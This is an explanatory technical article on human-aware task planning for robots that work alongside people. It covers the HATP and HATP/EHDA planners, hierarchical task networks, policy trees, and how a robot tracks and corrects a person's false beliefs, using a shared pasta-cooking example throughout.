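# Human-aware task planning for human-robot teams modelled as independent rational agents, and its limits

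## Why a robot plans for a person it cannot command

Human-aware task planning chooses a robot's actions using an explicit model of what a nearby or cooperating person can do, knows and may choose to do. It draws on both automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions lead to a goal, and the study of how people and robots interact. Classical planners assume that only the actions they schedule change the world. That assumption fails when a person is in the same room, because the person also acts and the planner cannot schedule what they do. The best-developed planners that address this problem come from LAAS-CNRS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, which often uses cooking pasta as an example task.

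*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) uses an example in which a robot and a person share a kitchen with a pot of water on the stove. The robot has to turn on the stove, the person has to fetch the pasta from the next room and pour it in, and either of them can salt the water. The robot also has to clean the counter, which is unrelated to the cooking. They have not agreed on an order, and the robot cannot decide whether the person salts the water before fetching the pasta or leaves straight away.

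Suppose the person leaves the kitchen right away, and the robot turns on the stove and salts the water while they are gone. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may well salt it again. A robot that had predicted this could tell the person about the salt, or wait to add it until the person was back to see it.

### Plans, states and task networks

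A task plan is an arrangement of actions that leads from the present situation to a finished task. The simplest plan is a sequence, but a plan has to branch if something outside the planner's control can happen along the way. The actions are things like "turn on the stove"; a separate motion planner works out the arm movements that turn the knob.

A state is a list of variables with their values: where the robot, the person and the pasta are, whether the stove is on, and whether the water has salt in it. A belief state, as the Toulouse group uses the term, is the same list filled in with what one agent takes to be true. Their planner keeps one list for the robot, which it assumes to be correct, and another that estimates what the person believes. The two lists agree before anyone acts. If the robot then salts the water without the person seeing, the lists differ on whether the water has salt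 in it. Neither list contains probabilities, so the modelled person is always certain, even when wrong. A real cook might be unsure about the salt, a case that Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) took up later in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*.

The planner gets its knowledge of cooking from a hierarchical task network, or HTN, which describes a task as abstract steps that "methods" break down into executable actions. For the pasta it might read:

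```
CookPasta    ->  PrepareWater and FetchPasta in any order, then pour pasta
PrepareWater ->  turn on stove, add salt
FetchPasta   ->  go to next room, grab pasta, return to kitchen
```

An HTN problem is a triple $(s_0, tn_0, D)$ of an initial state, an initial network of tasks, and a domain. The domain $D=(O,M)$ consists of operators, which are executable actions with preconditions and effects, and methods. In the search described in *HATP* (Lallement, de Silva and Alami, 2014), the planner takes an abstract task, picks a method whose precondition holds in the current state, and replaces the task with the steps in that method. It repeats this until only executable actions remain. If no method applies to a task, it goes back and tries a different method for an earlier one.

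This is usually faster than searching through every possible sequence of actions, since whoever wrote the methods has already ruled most of them out, but it makes the planner less flexible. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that an HTN planner can only produce plans that follow the decomposition it started with, so unforeseen goals and events are hard to handle. The same limit applies when the network describes what a person will do. A designer can include waiting or leaving among the person's possible actions, but the planner cannot predict that a cook will decide to make soup instead if the network doesn't include that option.

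### Independent and rational, in a loose sense

In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) describe recent planners as modelling "a team of independent, rational agents". Both adjectives have weaker meanings here than in economics.

"Independent" means that each agent has its own beliefs, agenda of tasks and repertoire of actions, and makes its own decisions. The robot is a controllable agent because the planner picks its next action. The person is an uncontrollable agent, whose choices the planner can predict or influence but cannot dictate. The robot's behaviour affects the person's, and Favier and colleagues want the robot to use this, for instance by creating circumstances that prompt a helpful action. The planner works with a model of this independent person. The task networks for both agents are inside the robot, and a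 human designer writes them.

In the Toulouse model, a person is "rational" if they take a step that their task network allows and that makes sense given their beliefs. Someone who believes the water is unsalted acts rationally in salting it, even if it has already been salted. The step need not be the best one. In game theory, a rational player picks the action with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs about what the other players will do, and this often narrows the prediction considerably. The Toulouse model gives the person no utility function, so every step that fits their task network and beliefs remains possible.

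The group also rejects the opposite extreme. In a 2023 talk, *Task Planning for a Collaborative Robot*, Favier describes people as "cooperative, rational and congruent" and therefore rejects min-max planning, which prepares for the most damaging move an opponent could make. According to slides by Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2025) titled *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner*, the planner uses the cost of the best option when the robot chooses and the mean cost of all the options when the person chooses. If the person has two options, leading to plans that cost 6 and 30, the planner counts 18. An adversarial planner would count 30, and one that expected a perfect teammate would count 6. Using the mean still makes a modest assumption about people, because it gives each option the same weight whether or not people favour one.

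According to the same slides, a person is not confined to the task at hand, may change goals or drop out, and may fail to do their part for reasons the robot never learns. This is hard to reconcile with "cooperative, rational and congruent". The planners handle this by letting the person choose freely, but only among the choices in the model.

### Sally, Anne and the salt

To predict people's actions from their beliefs, a robot needs some version of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and infer their behaviour from them. Psychologists test for it in young children with a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is, while one who answers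 "in the basket" has kept track of Sally's false belief separately from the truth. Children acquire this ability between about three and five years of age.

The pasta example follows the Sally-Anne test, with salt in place of the marble and a robot that is trying to help in place of Anne. Robots could already do part of this reasoning during execution. In 2016, Devin and Alami had a robot estimate what its partner knew as the two carried out a shared plan, and speak up when a gap in that knowledge threatened the plan. That robot could only react to such gaps, whereas one that reasons the same way while planning can foresee a predictable absence, such as a trip to the next room for pasta, and arrange its own actions around it. To do this, the planner keeps a record of what the person was in a position to notice.

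### One plan for two

The Toulouse work did not begin with an uncontrollable person. Its first planner, HATP (the Human-Aware Task Planner), dates from 2006 and stayed in development until 2018. HATP writes a single shared plan covering the robot and its human partners, and a good deal of its originality lies in how it judges such a plan. Montreuil, Clodic and Alami (2007), in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, give each plan $P$ a social score,

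$$S(P)=\sum_{a\in P} c(a)+\sum_{k\in V(P)} p(k),$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ to the agent who performs it, $V(P)$ is the set of social rules that the plan breaks, and $p(k)$ is the penalty for breaking rule $k$. Lower is better. The cost can reflect dislike as well as difficulty, so the planner steers away from giving a person a job they can do but hate.

There are six kinds of social rule. One penalises undesirable states, such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time. Another penalises undesirable sequences, such as the robot putting an object down just before the person picks it up. A third discourages a poor way of doing a subtask when a better one is available. The other three apply to the whole plan. They discourage giving one agent nearly all the work, making the two agents constantly wait for each other, and presenting the person with an outline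 that is too complicated to follow.

Montreuil and his coauthors illustrate this with a simulated man, Bob, who is at the sofa and wants a drink. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on a table. They ran SHOP2, an established HTN planner, with action costs but no social penalties. In the best plan it found in 30 seconds, Bob contributes to several subtasks without finishing any, and the robot delivers the bottle by leaving it on the sofa for him to pick up. HATP searched all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds and divided the work more neatly, with Bob getting the glass and the robot doing almost everything involving the bottle. If Bob announces that split himself, HATP can start from it and finish in 3.9 seconds. The second plan looks better, but this is one simulated scenario, and HATP's own designers judged the plan easier to understand.

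Soon after, *A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot* (Alili, Alami and Montreuil, 2009) reported a run with a real robot and a human partner in a realistic setup. By 2014, HATP split its finished solution into one stream of actions per agent, with links marking where one agent had to wait for another. It also used social rules to filter completed plans. At run time, a controller carried out the robot's stream and used a dialogue module to tell the other agents which actions to perform and in what order.

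The 2007 planner was meant to propose a plan and wait for the person to approve it, and the robot architecture in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) lets the person contest a plan or ask for changes. When people in this field say that HATP treats the person as controllable, they mean that it chooses Bob's actions as freely as the robot's while searching for a plan. The resulting plan has no branch for Bob changing his mind. Lagomarsino and colleagues, who are outside the group, describe the original planner's limitation in much the same way. They say it assumes that the person shares the robot's goal and will follow the plan, which excludes adaptation along the way.

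The last published version of the original planner, *HATP* (Lallement, de Silva and Alami, 2018), includes an extension that stores each agent's beliefs as a distinct world state, but it still has no separate process for the person's decisions.

### A robot that works around the person

A group at Örebro University in Sweden had meanwhile designed a robot that forecasts a person's actions instead of planning them. Their project page, *Human-aware task planning for mobile robots*, gives the example of a robot that plans to clean the living room while its owner is out walking the dog. *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner* (Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2009) already calls the robot controllable and the human uncontrollable, more than a decade before the Toulouse planners adopted the distinction.

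A plan-recognition module uses sensors in the home to produce several candidate "agendas", each a list of things the person may be about to do, with a probability. Since the robot does not know which agenda is correct, the planner works with a probability distribution over situations and produces a policy that branches on later sensor readings. Interaction constraints limit what the robot may do. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, must never be in the same room as the person. The person's actions can also create work, as when cooking breakfast dirties a clean kitchen floor.

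Cirillo and colleagues tested the planner on automatically generated problems. The first set had 81 problems in a three-room flat, with one, three or five candidate agendas of one, three or five actions each. Planning time grew with both the number of agendas and their length. Adding hand-written rules, such as one that makes the robot clean a dirty room whenever it can, cut the time almost tenfold without changing the quality of the policies. On a harder set of 450 problems, about 5 per cent of the solutions found with the rules achieved less of the robot's goals, though the loss was never more than 6 per cent.

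They also ran the whole system once in a real home environment. One user followed a morning routine taken from six that the designers had written in advance. The recogniser narrowed the six to two, the robot's plan branched on whether the sensors had registered the end of the user's rest in the living room, and the robot took the right branch. The run shows that the parts work together, but it is little evidence that the system can forecast what people will do, because the user was following a script the robot already had.

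A deeper limit of the formalism is that an agenda is a fixed list, so the modelled person carries on regardless of what the robot does. That is reasonable for the Örebro robot, a vacuum cleaner that shares no task with the person and whose job is to stay out of the way. It fails in the pasta example, where the person's next step depends on whether they think the robot has added the salt.

In 2021 and 2022, the Toulouse group combined the shared task of HATP, which gave the person no freedom, with the freedom of Cirillo's planner, which had no shared task. In *A Human-Aware Task Planner Explicitly Reasoning About Human and Robot Decision*, Buisan and Alami (2021) start from the complaint that robots either ask people for occasional help or hand them the lead on the whole task. Buisan's doctoral thesis, *Planning For Both Robot and Human*, separates the two agents' action models and decisions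 and uses them to produce conditional plans. Buisan, Favier, Mayima and colleagues (2022) gave the planner its lasting name in *HATP/EHDA*, where the added letters stand for "Emulation of Human Decisions and Actions". The planner uses the person's own task network to work out what they might do next, and plans how the robot will respond to each possibility.

### How anyone would know that it works

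Proofs provide the clearest evidence. In 2023, Favier and his coauthors proved that their extended planner is sound, meaning that the robot can execute every branch of the policy it produces, and complete, meaning that it finds a policy when one exists. The proofs take the model of the person as given and do not address whether an actual cook behaves like the model. Experiments on computer-generated problems largely share this limitation. They can measure how often a planner finds a valid plan, how long it takes and how often the robot has to speak, but if the simulated person comes from the same task network that the planner uses, a high score mostly confirms that the software is internally consistent. The baselines also need scrutiny, because in 2023 the Toulouse group knew of no other implemented planner for an uncontrollable person with distinct beliefs and so compared their new planner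 with their own previous one.

Studies with people can contradict the model in ways that simulations cannot. In one, 25 participants worked with a simulated robot that either followed their lead or took the lead itself. Such studies are small and cover one or two tasks, so a good result in one kitchen or on one table of blocks may not hold elsewhere. Experiments from outside robotics can directly test whether people act sensibly on their beliefs and whether their choices are as separate from their partner's as the model assumes. Trials of language models and learned policies can help show whether anyone still needs to write the model of the person by hand.

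## Formal theory: two agents, two task models and one policy tree

HATP/EHDA plans by simulating the whole task before it begins, alternating between the robot's actions and the person's. This produces a tree like the one a chess program searches, except that the robot and the person share the goal of completing the task. The robot's plan is a pruned version of this tree, with one action for each of the robot's turns and a branch for each action the person might take. Both founding papers illustrate the idea with a single example. In *A Human-Aware Task Planner Explicitly Reasoning About Human and Robot Decision*, a robot and a person assemble a table.

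### Two models inside one robot

The planner stores the same five things about each agent: beliefs, an agenda, an action model, a plan and triggers. For the pasta task they look roughly like this.

| | Robot | Person, as the robot models them |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The true state of the kitchen | An estimate of what the person takes to be true |
| Agenda | Cook pasta, clean counter | Cook pasta |
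| Action model | Can turn on the stove, add salt, clean | Can add salt, fetch pasta, pour it |
| Plan | Actions so far (empty at the start) | Predicted actions so far (empty at the start) |
| Triggers | Reactions to events | Reactions to events |

Favier and colleagues wrote the planning problem formally in 2023 as a triple of pairs:

$$P_{rh}=\big(\langle s^r_0,s^h_0\rangle,\ \langle tn^r_0,tn^h_0\rangle,\ \langle D_r,D_h\rangle\big)$$

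This is the ordinary HTN problem with every part doubled. The first pair contains the agents' initial beliefs, and the person's, $s^h_0$, can be wrong. The second contains their initial agendas. Each agenda is a task network, a set of tasks with constraints such as which must come first. The third contains their domains, meaning the actions and methods available to each agent. The triple does not include triggers, although the software stores them with each agent.

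Because each agent has its own domain, the designer can give them different abilities. Their agendas can also differ and need not overlap at all. The robot can start with a task that doesn't involve the person and later ask them for help.

The model has no explicit variable for the person's mood or intentions. Favier and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that these affect what people do but are hard to represent, so the designer captures them only implicitly. For example, a tired cook and an energetic one have the same task network, so if they would act differently, the network has to contain both courses of action and the planner prepares for both.

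### What happens in one turn

The central operation is refinement, which turns an agenda into a list of things the agent could do next. Given an agenda $tn$ and the agent's beliefs $s$, it returns

$$\mathrm{ref}(tn,s)=\{(a_1,tn_1),\dots,(a_j,tn_j)\},$$

where each $a_i$ is a possible next action and $tn_i$ is what would remain on the agenda afterwards. To find these pairs, the planner breaks down the first abstract task until it reaches an executable action. If several methods apply, it uses all of them and keeps the results separate. The original HATP could settle on one method and go back only if that failed, but a planner that has to prepare for an uncontrollable person needs the full list.

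Suppose the person moves first in the pasta task. Their agenda contains one abstract task, cooking pasta, and refining it gives two possible first actions, adding salt or going to the next room. The planner then takes these steps:

1. It opens a branch for each possible action and adds the action to that agent's plan.
2. It replaces the agent's agenda with whatever remains to be done in that branch.
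3. It applies the action's effects to the beliefs.
4. It checks both agents' triggers and adds any reactions to their agendas.
5. It passes the turn to the other agent and starts again with their agenda.

Refinement always uses the acting agent's own beliefs. If someone has moved the pasta into the kitchen without the person knowing, the person's list still includes a trip to the next room. The original solver was much cruder at the third step. It assumed that both agents notice every action, wherever they are, so a person in the next room would know that the robot had just salted the water.

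A trigger is a rule that adds a new task to the agenda when an agent's beliefs match a condition. Triggers represent people's responses to events, as opposed to steps in a recipe. For instance, a trigger might make the person turn down the heat when the pot boils over. Designers could also use triggers to patch the original solver's treatment of beliefs, by changing the task networks whenever a belief was likely to be wrong. Favier and his coauthors considered this cumbersome, and it had to be repeated for each new task.

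Sometimes an agent has nothing to do on their turn, and the planner fills the gap with one of two special actions. It inserts WAIT when the agent still has tasks but cannot currently perform any of them. It inserts IDLE when the agenda is empty. To see both, imagine that the person starts with the pasta already in hand and salts the water first. The robot can then either clean the counter or turn on the stove:

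```
Robot cleans first:
  person: add salt  ->  robot: clean counter  ->  person: WAIT
  ->  robot: turn on stove  ->  person: pour pasta  ->  robot: IDLE

Robot turns on the stove first:
  person: add salt  ->  robot: turn on stove  ->  person: pour pasta
  ->  robot: clean counter  ->  person: IDLE
```

Both sequences finish the job, but the first leaves the person standing with a bag of pasta. A long run of these filler actions usually means something has gone wrong, such as the person waiting for a step the robot has already done. In their 2022 tests of the original solver, Favier and colleagues counted four or more in a row as a deadlock.

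### From every possibility to one policy

The finished search tree has OR nodes, where the robot acts, and AND nodes, where the person acts. To turn the tree into a policy, the planner keeps one branch at each OR node, because the robot needs only one good action, and all the branches at each AND node, because the robot needs a response to every action the person might take.

Papers in this area label the nodes differently. Shekhar and colleagues, for instance, label each node by the move that created it, so a robot's move creates AND nodes. When the agents strictly alternate, this is equivalent to labelling nodes by who chooses next, because the person always chooses after the robot moves.

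In the formal definition, the solution is a tree $G=(V,E)$. Each vertex is the robot's belief about the state of the world, and each edge is a single action by one of the agents. The tree splits wherever the person has several possible actions $o^h_1,\dots,o^h_m$. Every path from the root to a leaf must be a valid way of completing the task, so the robot needs a workable continuation after each choice the model allows.

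Favier and colleagues call this solution "implicitly coordinated". The robot and the person never agree on a plan, and the person does not need to know that one exists. While they work, the robot watches what the person does and follows the matching branch, which HATP's single shared plan did not allow.

### How the planner compares its options

Several policies may complete the task, so the planner must rank them. It starts by assigning a cost to every complete branch. Favier and colleagues' 2025 slides list four components of this cost: the cost of the actions, a social cost, a penalty for undesired states and a penalty for undesired sequences of actions. Both kinds of penalty also appear in HATP. A sequence penalty depends on several steps together, which is one reason to evaluate the whole branch instead of scoring each action separately.

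The planner then works backwards from the ends of the branches. If $V(n)$ is the value of node $n$, and $n_1,\dots,n_k$ are the nodes that follow it, the rule is

$$V(n)=\begin{cases}\text{cost of the whole branch} & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf}\\[4pt] \min_i V(n_i) & \text{if it is the robot's turn (OR)}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(n_i) & \text{if it is the person's turn (AND)}\end{cases}$$

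In the example on the slides, a node where the person chooses between plans with costs of 6 and 9 has a value of 7.5, and one where the person chooses between plans with costs of 5 and 30 has a value of 17.5. The second node is less attractive, even though it leads to the lowest-cost plan, because the person could just as well choose the plan with a cost of 30.

An invented example shows how much the averaging matters. The robot can do A or B, and after either action the person has two choices:

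| Robot's action | Cost after the person's first choice | Cost after their second choice | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 13 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

A can turn out very well or rather badly depending on what the person does, while B is mediocre in every case. HATP/EHDA picks A because 12 is less than 14, whereas a planner that guards against the worst case picks B because 15 is less than 20.

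The mean is the correct expected cost only if the person is equally likely to take each option. Suppose instead that after A they take the cost-4 option with probability $p$ and the cost-20 option otherwise. The expected cost of A is then $4p+20(1-p)=20-16p$. If the expected cost of B stays at 14, A is better whenever $p$ is above 3/8, so the planner can misjudge this person by a fair amount and still choose correctly. But if the person takes the cost-20 option two times out of three, the expected cost of A is about 14.7 and the robot should choose B.

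How likely such an error is depends on whether the person can see that an option will make far more work for everyone, and the planner's rule does not account for this. If they can see it, a cooperative person will probably avoid that option, and the mean makes A look worse than it is. If they can't, for example because they don't know the water is already salted, they have no reason to avoid the option and may even favour it out of habit, as a cook who always salts the water first would.

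The mean also depends, less obviously, on how the designer divides up the person's options. Suppose the higher-cost choice after A is to fetch a lid, and the designer lists "fetch the left-hand lid" and "fetch the right-hand lid" as separate actions. Each still leads to a cost of 20, so the mean for A becomes $(4+20+20)/3$, or about 14.7, and the planner switches to B even though neither the kitchen nor the cook has changed. Any rule that gives equal weight to every item on a list has this weakness.

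Not all of the Toulouse group's planners use averaging. The solver by Shekhar and colleagues returns the solution with the best worst case, which is B in the example. In a talk the year before, Favier had ruled out worst-case methods on the grounds that people are cooperative. The two positions are in tension but not strictly incompatible, since a cautious planner can guard against an honest mistake without treating the person as an opponent. Still, planners from the same laboratory can recommend different actions for the same costs and the same person, and neither rule is based on data about how often people make each choice.

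Favier's doctoral thesis, *Human-aware robot task planning* (2024), instead selects plans using an estimate of what the person prefers, such as finishing the task quickly or being free to leave early. A 2026 talk, *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation*, still takes this approach. It aims for a policy that fits any decision the person makes, including doing nothing, and satisfies their estimated preferences as well as possible. Estimated preferences are a more plausible basis for choosing than equal weights, but the robot now has to estimate them correctly or cope when it doesn't.

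### Getting the person to help

The robot cannot choose the person's action, but its own actions affect which options the person has next. If it puts the pasta on the kitchen counter in front of the person, a method for picking up the pasta there becomes applicable, and the person may no longer need to walk to the next room. The search needs no special rule for this, because bringing the pasta is just another branch at an OR node. The planner chooses that branch if it saves enough effort later to justify the effort of bringing the pasta.

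The robot can also ask the person for help. One way to model this request is with a trigger. The robot's question changes what the person believes about the situation, and the trigger then adds the requested task to the person's agenda. On the person's next turn, refinement lists the helpful action among those they might take. A robot that starts a job alone can therefore end up sharing it.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how the designer expects people to respond. In the invented example, suppose the robot can ask the person, as part of doing A, to take the option that leads to a cost of 4. If the modelled person always agrees, the request reduces the expected cost from 12 to 4, so asking is worthwhile if the cost of asking is less than 8. If the person may also ignore the request and choose freely as before, with a mean cost of 12, the planner averages the two reactions, 4 and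 12, and gets 8. Asking is then worthwhile only if its cost is less than 4. If the designer leaves out the possibility of refusal, the planner will therefore overestimate the benefit of asking, and the robot will ask for help too often.

A planner also needs to consider that a request interrupts the person, who may not understand it. Buisan's thesis on this problem, *Planning For Both Robot and Human*, includes an algorithm for generating referring expressions, the phrases that pick out one object among several, such as "the red cup next to the sink". A task planner can use the algorithm to check in advance whether the robot can say which object it means, and how long the description must be. This helps the planner avoid plans that deadlock because the robot needs to ask for something it cannot describe.

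### Limits built into the model

HATP/EHDA requires a designer to write a model of what the person can do and how they might do it, and Favier and colleagues list access to this model among their assumptions. Cooking pasta takes only a few methods, but a day's work in a workshop would take a great many, and the designer would have to anticipate the habits of people they may never have met. Some of this work can be automated. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a system that builds a hierarchical task model from videos of a person assembling something, by working out which steps have to follow one another and which can happen in parallel. However, what the person believed at each step, which HATP/EHDA also has to predict, is harder to infer from videos.

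The second limit is that only one agent acts at a time, whereas two cooks in a real kitchen can work at once. Favier and colleagues suggest looking, after planning, for actions in the two agents' streams that can safely overlap because neither supplies something the other needs. This works when one agent cleans the counter while the other fetches the pasta, but not when their actions affect each other, as when both reach for the same spoon. The researchers claim soundness and completeness only for problems where the designer has handled such cases carefully. The problem definition also contains no durations, so adding a pinch of salt and walking down the corridor each take one turn.

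According to the 2023 paper, alternating turns often lets the planner consider a wider range of situations, because the person's options can include delaying or leaving. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* (Favier and Alami, 2024) describes the group's later planner for simultaneous action, but the 2025 slides still list lifting a table together as future work.

The third limit is computational, because the planner builds the entire search space before it selects a policy with a standard search method, such as A\* (which finds shortest paths) or AO\* (its counterpart for AND/OR trees). Generating everything is useful for the theory, because the 2023 completeness proof assumes that the underlying search can produce every possible plan. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the task. A task of 20 turns has about a million branches with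 two options at every turn, and about 3.5 billion with three.

Task networks limit the number of options per turn, and the planner can reduce the search further by merging branches that reach the same state. The robot can also do some of the planning during the task. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a planner for collaborative assembly, User-Aware Hierarchical Task Planning, in which the robot observes the person whenever it is idle and works out its possible actions from that point. The person has already made some choices by then, so the robot can ignore every branch that began with a different choice.

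## Formal theory: tracking false beliefs and deciding when to speak or wait

If a robot salts the water while the cook is in the next room, the cook may come back and salt it again. To predict this, a planner has to work out what the cook missed. The original HATP/EHDA solver can't do this because it assumes that both agents notice every action. Favier, Shekhar and Alami replaced this assumption in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) with rules for what a person can notice from where they are. Their robot speaks up when the person is about to act on a false belief. In 2023 they also let the robot delay an action until the person is there to see it.

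### Four entries for every fact

The extended planner stores four things about each fact: its true value, an estimate of what the person believes, the place it belongs to, and its type, which is observable or inferable. A fact is observable if a person can check it by looking, such as whether a stove is lit. It is inferable if they can't see it and have to watch the action that changes it, such as whether water has been salted. The planner's rules for updating beliefs don't account for a person tasting the water.

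At the start of the pasta task, the entries are:

| Fact | True value | Person's estimated belief | Place | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on | no | no | kitchen | observable |
| Salt in water | no | no | kitchen | inferable |
| Counter clean | no | no | kitchen | inferable |
| Where the pasta is | next room | next room | next room | observable |

Formally, a state is a tuple of six parts,

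$$s_i=(\mathrm{val}_i,\ \mathrm{val}^H_i,\ \mathrm{obs}_i,\ \mathrm{loc}_i,\ tn^R_i,\ tn^H_i).$$

For a fact $x$, $\mathrm{val}_i(x)$ is the true value, which the robot always knows, and $\mathrm{val}^H_i(x)$ is the person's estimated belief. The person has a false belief about $x$ when $\mathrm{val}^H_i(x)\neq\mathrm{val}_i(x)$. The fact's type, $\mathrm{obs}_i(x)$, stays the same during the task, but its place, $\mathrm{loc}_i(x)$, can change, as when the person carries the pasta into the kitchen. The last two parts are the agendas of the robot and the person.

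Labelling facts in this way saves the designer work. Many planners that reason about beliefs use dynamic epistemic logic, a formal language for describing how events change what agents know, and they usually need each action's description to include its effects on everyone's beliefs. For "walk into the kitchen", the designer would have to list everything a person might notice on arrival. In the Toulouse planner, the designer records once that the stove is observable and in the kitchen, and general rules determine what a person who walks in would notice.

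### Learning by watching and by looking

The Toulouse group calls these rules situation assessment, meaning the planner's estimate of what an agent learns from its surroundings. They depend on co-presence, which means that two agents are in the same place. A place is any area where agents notice each other's activity and can see every observable fact. The designer sets the boundaries between places.

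After each action $a$, the planner applies an inference rule, which covers what the person learns from the action itself:

$$\mathrm{val}'^{H}_{i+1}(x)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if } a \text{ sets } x \text{ to } w \text{ and the person performs or witnesses } a\\[4pt] \mathrm{val}^{H}_{i}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The person witnesses an action if they are co-present with the acting agent just before or just after it. Because only one agent acts at a time, checking both moments matters only when the robot moves between places. For example, a person in the kitchen sees the robot come in from another room.

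The planner then applies an observation rule, which covers what the person learns by looking around:

$$\mathrm{val}^{H}_{i+1}(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{val}_{i+1}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is observable and the person is in its place}\\[4pt] \mathrm{val}'^{H}_{i+1}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A cook who returns to the kitchen therefore learns that the stove is on but keeps their old belief about the salt.

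The planner also applies the observation rule once before anyone acts, which removes some of the false beliefs a person may start with. Suppose a person in the kitchen thinks the pasta is in the next room, but someone has moved it into the kitchen. The original solver predicts that the person will walk to the next room and try to grab pasta that isn't there, so the plan fails. The extended planner predicts that they will see the pasta in the kitchen, so nobody has to tell them where it is.

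Co-presence is only a rough guide to what people notice. A cook at the sink with their back to the stove is in the kitchen, so the planner treats them as seeing the robot add the salt. The group's own 2022 illustration has the same problem. While a man sits distracted at a table, a robot puts sugar in his coffee and pushes the cup towards him. When he looks up, he can see that the cup has moved but can't tell that there is sugar in it. The formal rules can represent him only if the designer treats being distracted as being in a different place. Smaller places would help with walls and partitions but not with lapses of attention.

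Both rules also leave a belief unchanged when the person has no new evidence about it. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, state the same principle as a hypothesis in their planning logic. They admit that the hypothesis is strong, since people usually become less confident over time about things they can't see. Their logic also separates beliefs that rest on current observation from "lucky beliefs", which happen to be true but no longer have that support. The cook's belief that the water is unsalted becomes lucky when the cook leaves the kitchen, and false when the robot adds the salt. The Toulouse planner has no category for lucky beliefs, so it records a change only when the robot adds the salt.

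### Which mistakes matter

People can be wrong about many things without any effect on the task. The planner therefore looks for relevant false beliefs, which change what the person would do next or what would happen when they did it. To find them, it refines the person's agenda once with their estimated beliefs and once with the true values, and compares the two lists of possible next actions. A relevant false belief exists if

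$$\mathrm{ref}(tn^H_i,\mathrm{val}^H_i)\neq\mathrm{ref}(tn^H_i,\mathrm{val}_i).$$

If the cook is back in the kitchen and doesn't know the salt has already been added, their beliefs lead to "add salt", while the true values lead to "pour pasta". The lists of actions differ, so the false belief is relevant. If the cook is wrong only about whether the counter is clean, both lists contain "pour pasta" and the robot doesn't need to correct the mistake.

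A false belief can also matter when the next action is the same. Imagine a task network that lets the person pour the pasta whether or not the water is salted, with a bland meal as the result if it isn't. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot has added salt will pour the pasta just as they would if they knew the truth, but they won't get the meal they expect. Favier and colleagues wrote a further condition for such cases in 2023:

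$$\{\gamma(s_i,a)\mid a\in \mathrm{ref}(tn^H_i,\mathrm{val}^H_i)\}\neq\{\gamma(s_i,a)\mid a\in \mathrm{ref}(tn^H_i,\mathrm{val}_i)\}$$

Here $\gamma(s_i,a)$ is the state reached by doing $a$ in $s_i$. Taken literally, this condition detects nothing new, because identical lists of actions applied to the same state must give identical results. Their 2022 description is closer to what they need, since it compares an action's effects under one agent's beliefs with its effects under the other's.

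The comparison doesn't measure whether a mistake does any harm. Suppose the cook knows about one wooden spoon but not the other one in the drawer. With true beliefs they would have two next actions instead of one, so the planner counts their ignorance as relevant and the robot tells them about a spoon they don't need. In 2022 Favier and colleagues called their reasoning "myopic" for this reason. They suggested that a better planner would look further ahead and weigh a mistake's overall effect on the task before deciding whether to correct it. The 2023 version still corrects every relevant false belief.

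### Finding the fewest facts to say

The comparison of next actions tells the planner that something in the person's beliefs needs correcting, but not which fact. To find out, the planner tries corrections in order of size:

1. It lists every fact about which the person is wrong.
2. For each of these facts, it creates a communication action that changes the person's belief to the true value.
3. It tries each communication action alone, then in pairs, then in threes, until no relevant false belief remains.

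The planner finds the smallest sufficient set of facts by breadth-first search, trying every shorter message before any longer one. Suppose the robot has salted the water and cleaned the counter while the cook was out. If it mentions only the counter, the cook will still go to add salt. Mentioning only the salt is enough for the cook to pour the pasta, so the planner chooses that message without correcting the cook's false belief about the counter.

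With $n$ wrong facts there are $2^n$ possible messages, including saying nothing, so ten wrong facts give 1,024. The planner may have to refine the person's agenda again for each message, although the search ends early if communicating one or two facts is enough.

A message with the fewest facts isn't always the easiest to follow. The model treats all communication actions as instantaneous and weights them equally, so "the stove is on" counts the same as a long explanation of which cupboard holds the colander. The search also minimises what the robot says at one moment, not over the whole task. If either of two facts would fix the person's next action but only one will matter again later, the search doesn't favour that one, even though choosing it would avoid a second message.

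The planner adds these messages to a branch as repairs and doesn't consider them alongside the robot's other actions. Favier and colleagues contrast this with the planner by Unhelkar, Li and Shah, which treats speaking as an ordinary action and weighs its benefits against its drawbacks. The Toulouse planner inserts the message before the action that the false belief would affect, and after the nearest moment when the two agents are together. Its designers acknowledge that the planner could find a better time to speak if it evaluated plans better.

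### Waiting until the person can see

Speech can be hard to hear in a noisy place, and listening takes effort. The 2023 planner therefore also considers delaying the robot's action so that the false belief never arises. It first builds the branch with the message, because this reveals which fact causes the problem. It then checks that the problem involves a single inferable fact and that the person wasn't already wrong about it at the start. If so, the planner works backwards through the branch to find the unseen robot action that caused the false belief.

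Just before that action, the planner opens a new branch. It fills the robot's turns with DELAY actions until the person is co-present, then has the robot perform the postponed action in front of them. The inference rule updates the person's belief, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything. If the person's next step depends on two unseen changes, the check fails and the robot has to speak.

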